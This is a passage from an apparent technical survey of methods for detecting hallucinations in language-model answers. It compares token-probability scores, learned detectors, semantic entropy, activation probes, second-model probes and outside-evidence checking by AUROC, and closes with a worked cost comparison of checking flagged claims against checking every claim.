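The three-token window scores about 0.02 higher than the minimum on average. Most of that gain comes from the Llama models on SQuAD and CoQA, two sets of questions about passages. With the Qwen models, the minimum is slightly better on CoQA.

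Neither score works well on SQuAD. In the main results, the three-token window had an AUROC of 0.54 there for Qwen2.5 7B. Perplexity, which reflects the average log-probability, had an AUROC below 0.5 for all four models, so wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than right ones. The paper doesn't explain this, but its labels may be part of the reason. Qiao and colleagues labelled answers by shared words or embedding similarity, which can mark long correct answers as wrong, and perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer.

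Averaging probabilities over a window of three tokens can't help with confident errors. The average is never below the lowest of the three probabilities, so at the same threshold it never flags an answer that the minimum doesn't.

### Using only the first token

Gabriel and Wang use the entropy of the 100 likeliest tokens at the start of the answer, after skipping filler such as "Answer:". They rescale it so that a higher score means more confidence:

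confidence = 1 − entropy / ln(100)

The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if 100 tokens share it equally. Two tokens with probability 0.50 each give 0.85, so a threshold chosen for token probabilities would be far too low for this score.

First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820 across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each tested on 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning with the model's main answer had a mean AUROC of 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is safer to call the two methods equally good. However, first-token confidence requires generating only one answer, while measuring agreement requires 11.

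Combining the two signals raised AUROC by 0.021 on average. Such a small gain makes sense for short, direct answers, where the first token often determines the rest of the answer. In those cases, sampling ten times mostly estimates probabilities the model has already computed.

Gabriel and Wang do not expect their score to catch falsehoods that a model states with high probability. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.03, the confidence is 0.97. They recommend adding retrieval, outside verification or human review where such errors are dangerous. They did not compare their score with the minimum or test it on long answers. The score also requires more alternatives per token than some services return.

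### Training a small model on the probabilities

A minimum or an average is a fixed formula, but a small model can learn from labelled answers how to combine the probabilities. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, split the entropy at each token into parts, one for each of the 15 likeliest candidates:

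contribution of the candidate at rank k = −p × log2(p), where p is its probability

For each rank, the method takes the average and the largest contribution over the answer. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then learns a weight for each of these 30 numbers. The largest contributions let one very uncertain token affect the result, much as it affects the minimum, and the averages capture uncertainty spread over many tokens.

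On TriviaQA, this method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 across four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for average entropy without training. Moslonka and colleagues also tested Quevedo and colleagues' classifier, which uses four features, including the minimum token probability. The new method outperformed it in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, by about two AUROC points on average. It took about 80 microseconds per answer, while comparing ten sampled answers took at least ten seconds. Without retraining, its AUROC on a second question set, WebQuestions, was only 0.65 to 0.73.

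*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) also keeps the order of the tokens. At each position, its detector takes the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and five numbers derived from them, such as entropy and the rank of the written token. A small recurrent network processes these values one position at a time, both forwards and backwards, and outputs a probability of hallucination. The network has five million parameters and was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses.

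In tests on ten groups of tasks, HALT's reported macro-F1 was 67.0 and perplexity's was 34.0. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for correct ones. The gap overstates HALT's advantage, because giving every response the same label would score 32.7 and assigning labels at random in realistic proportions would score 50.7. With one threshold for all tasks, perplexity hardly separated the responses. HALT's AUROC on the same test was 0.72. The main comparison doesn't include minimum token probability.

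The order of the tokens seems to carry information. Classifiers given only summary statistics for each response scored at most 43.0, while the weakest network that processed the full sequence scored 55.1.

The responses in this test came from many sources, and a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied the probabilities. On answers that Llama itself wrote, HALT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 on news summaries to 0.90 on SQuAD. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to probabilities from Qwen2.5 7B, macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0. Each model therefore needs its own detector, but training one takes only minutes on a single graphics processor.

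Neither paper reports how many confident errors its method catches. A trained detector might use differences that a threshold ignores, such as which alternative tokens also had some probability. But if a false answer has the same probabilities as a correct one at every position, no calculation on those probabilities can distinguish them. Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss false facts that a model has memorised.

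### Asking the same question several times

Repeated sampling adds information about what the model writes on other attempts. In the 2024 method by Farquhar and colleagues, the model answers a question ten times and a second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)

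If six of ten answers name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten name the same city, it is zero regardless of wording. Differences in wording therefore cause fewer false alarms than with the minimum.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. A simpler version of semantic entropy, which counts how many answers share each meaning, performed about as well. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with closed models that don't return them.

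Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, and the program wrongly flagged them because it treated the two dates as different meanings.

Long texts are harder to compare because one version of a biography may describe a person's family while another describes their career. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. A biography with 50 claims would need at least 150 extra answers.

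Sampling can catch a confident error if the answer changes between attempts, which seems to be what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA.

### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all name Sydney about 74% of the time. When they do, the semantic entropy computed from them is zero, the same as for a correct answer the model always gives.

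Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on such errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as repeated if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's greedy answer, and as varying otherwise. The table shows their AUROC results, averaged over four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. The next part explains the probes in the last four rows, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

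| Signal | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus second model, same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probe plus second model, other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |

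Among the untrained methods, semantic entropy is the best at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Its poor result on repeated errors follows almost directly from their definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. If every repeated error had an entropy of zero and 10% of correct answers had an entropy above zero, the AUROC would be 0.45.

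The result for token probabilities is more informative, because answers can agree in meaning even when the model is unsure of the wording. These probabilities scored 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. Tan and colleagues combined the probabilities over the whole answer, so the minimum might do somewhat better or worse.

Their sampling temperature of 0.5 also makes repetition more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.80 and the right one 0.20. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and there is about a 40% chance that all 15 samples give it. At a temperature of 1, that chance is only 4%. Sampling at a higher temperature could therefore expose some of these errors.

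On SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but errors that repeated across samples stayed about as common or became slightly more so. This held for Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow, so comparing samples becomes less useful for finding mistakes.

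#### Errors about a source text

Repeated sampling also has trouble detecting errors about a text in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) separated errors caused by missing knowledge from answers that contradict the prompt or go beyond it. Semantic entropy was the best detector of errors caused by missing knowledge, which included invented details about people and things that don't exist. The models had no facts to draw on, so they gave different details each time.

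Semantic entropy did much worse when the errors concerned the prompt. One test used passages that contradicted themselves, so the questions had no valid answer. With Qwen2.5 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.47, and perplexity had 0.50. Hajji and colleagues suggest that contradictory passages lead a model to give similar answers each time.

A method that combines attention weights with token probabilities reached 0.72 on the same test. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, so low attention to the passage can mean the model is relying on something else. The method needs only one generated answer, but it requires access to the model's internals.

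That advantage may be overstated, because Hajji and colleagues tuned a setting of the attention method on the same benchmarks they used to evaluate it. When they pooled all their datasets, the best attention method led semantic entropy by less than 0.05 for each of the six models.

### Classifiers on internal activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers which activations tend to accompany errors. A trained probe adds little computation, but it needs labelled data for training and access to the model's activations, which outside developers don't have for closed models.

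Activations can contain information that the final probabilities don't show. Tan and colleagues trained probes specifically on repeated errors, and the probes detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for token probabilities. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

Most probes use the activations at one fixed position, usually the last token. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, instead give every token a risk score and average roughly the highest tenth of the scores. Training pushes this average up for wrong answers and down for right ones, so the detector learns which tokens matter without token-level labels.

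Niu and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 across three models and four question sets, using one answer per question. Adding semantic entropy raised the range to 0.77 to 0.90 but required repeated sampling. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.64 to 0.83. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for labelling and discarded examples when its verdicts were inconsistent, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They also didn't report confident errors separately.

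In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically for confident errors on questions the model could answer, raising the share of these errors in the training data to 65%. The resulting probes handled 1% to 5% more of them than existing methods. Ordinary probes came next, followed by methods based on certainty, and prompting the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Simhi and colleagues describe the gains as slight and the problem as unsolved.

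#### Moving a probe to a new task

A probe may learn features of its training questions instead of general signs of error. Tan and colleagues tested this by training probes on one question set and testing them on the other. AUROC fell by 0.02 for varying errors and by 0.06 for repeated errors, which are the ones probes are most needed to detect.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classifier trained on a model's final activations. Its average AUROC was 0.687, well below semantic entropy's, and it did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. Niu and colleagues' method transferred better, losing at most 4.5% on a new question set. All these tests used fairly short factual questions, so they don't show how the methods would perform on, for example, legal summaries.

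The probes in *HACK* worked almost as well when the prompt's wording changed, but this is an easier test because the questions came from the same dataset. Using a probe on a different model is probably harder. When two models could both answer a set of questions, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe works better when trained on examples from the model it will monitor.

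#### Adding a second model

The differences between models can also help detection. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made repeated errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore pass the question and answer through a second model, train another probe on its activations, and combine the two scores:

combined score = (1 − w) × score from the first model + w × score from the second

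The weight w is chosen on validation data. The second model doesn't generate anything, so the extra computation is one pass over the text. For repeated errors on a new dataset, this method raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83.

Most of the benefit of combining two models can come from the second model alone. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to SciQ questions, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Even combining Qwen's probe with one on a three-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.845.

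This approach could also work for a closed model, since an open second model needs only the finished text. But models learn from much of the same material, so the second model may share a popular misconception and treat the false answer as correct too.

### Checking against outside evidence

Outside evidence is the only option here that doesn't depend on a model's own state. A system splits the response into claims, searches for sources and has a person or a model check whether they support each claim. If a reliable source lists Canberra as Australia's capital, the claim that Sydney is the capital fails even if the model gave it a probability of 0.97. Varshney and colleagues' web search worked this way.

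A system can also retrieve evidence before it answers, without needing a low token probability to trigger retrieval. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes systems that compose answers from a set of approved sources, which makes it safer to refuse when the sources don't cover the question. Their answers can still misstate what the sources say.

An evidence check can fail at either the search or the reading, so its recall is roughly a product:

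false claims caught = chance of finding the right evidence × chance of reading it correctly

If each step works 90% of the time (an invented figure), the check catches only 81% of the false claims it examines.

A search may return nothing useful, a page about someone with the same name, or a page that repeats the error, and the checking model may give a verdict anyway. In Hajji and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B's answers had an average accuracy score of 0.86 when a passage contained the answer, but only 0.27 when it didn't, because the model often answered regardless. A checker therefore needs the option to report that the evidence is insufficient.

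Token probabilities can help identify failed retrieval. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had models answer them with and without the relevant pages. Their detector, trained only on trivia questions, recognised answers written without those pages (AUROC 0.82 to 0.94). The test covers only one report, but it suggests that a system could search again when the risk score is high.

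A checker can find the right page and still misread it. If an article said that Rick Mahler died in Jupiter, Florida, a checker could wrongly count that as support for the claim that he was born there. Checkers can also reject correct claims, and Varshney and colleagues' system rejected 32% of correct concepts.

Adding retrieval to a detector does not guarantee good results. Shapiro and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.53 for FAVA, a seven-billion-parameter detector paired with a retriever, on a set of human-labelled responses. HALT, which uses no outside evidence, scored 0.61 on the same set.

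### Checking every claim or only the flagged ones

An invented example shows how much a system saves by checking only low-scoring claims, and how many false claims it misses. Suppose the system writes 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false, and each check costs one cent. The score flags 70% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones for checking. The check catches 90% of the false claims it examines and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones.

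| | Check flagged claims | Check every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 2,250 | 10,000 |
| Cost | $22.50 | $100.00 |
| False claims caught | 315 | 450 |
| False claims left | 185 | 50 |
| True claims rejected | 38 | 190 |

Checking only flagged claims costs about 7 cents per error caught. Checking the rest costs another $77.50 and catches 135 more errors, or about 57 cents each. It also rejects 152 more true claims. If each of those rejections costs 10 cents, full checking is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about 69 cents:

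($77.50 + 152 × $0.10) / 135 = $0.69

Selective checking may be good enough for a casual trivia app, but in medicine or law, the harm from a missed error could easily far outweigh the expense of checking every answer.

Selective checking would leave the 150 false claims with high scores, or 1.5% of the total, even if every check were perfect. Full checking leaves 0.5% false in this example, and a better search or a more careful checker could lower that.

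Checking every claim becomes more attractive as checks get cheaper. One search may provide evidence for several claims in the same paragraph, and the system can store results for claims that recur. At a tenth of a cent per check, catching each extra error in the example would cost about 6 cents, before counting the true claims rejected.

The table below compares the options. The results come from different models, questions and labels, so small differences between rows mean little.

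| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Reported result | Can it catch confident errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Average AUROC 0.70 in Chauhan and colleagues' tests | No |
| Lowest Span Confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | Average AUROC 0.74 | No |
| First-token confidence | 100 probabilities at one position | Almost none | Average AUROC 0.82 | No |
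| Entropy production | 15 probabilities per token, labelled answers | About 80 microseconds | AUROC 0.82–0.86 on TriviaQA | Unlikely if the model memorised the error |
| HALT | 20 log-probabilities per token, labelled answers | One pass through a small network | AUROC 0.72 on mixed tasks | Not reported |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | Ten more answers and a comparison of meanings | Average AUROC 0.79 | Only if the answer changes between attempts |
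| Activation probe | Access to activations, labelled answers | Almost none | AUROC 0.75–0.81 on repeated errors | Some, but fewer on new tasks |
| Probe plus second model | An open second model, labelled answers | One pass through the second model | AUROC 0.83–0.86 on repeated errors | Some, unless both models share the error |
| Outside evidence | Reliable sources and a checker | A search and a check for each claim | 88% of hallucinated concepts found by Varshney and colleagues | Yes, if the system checks the claim, finds the right evidence and reads it correctly |
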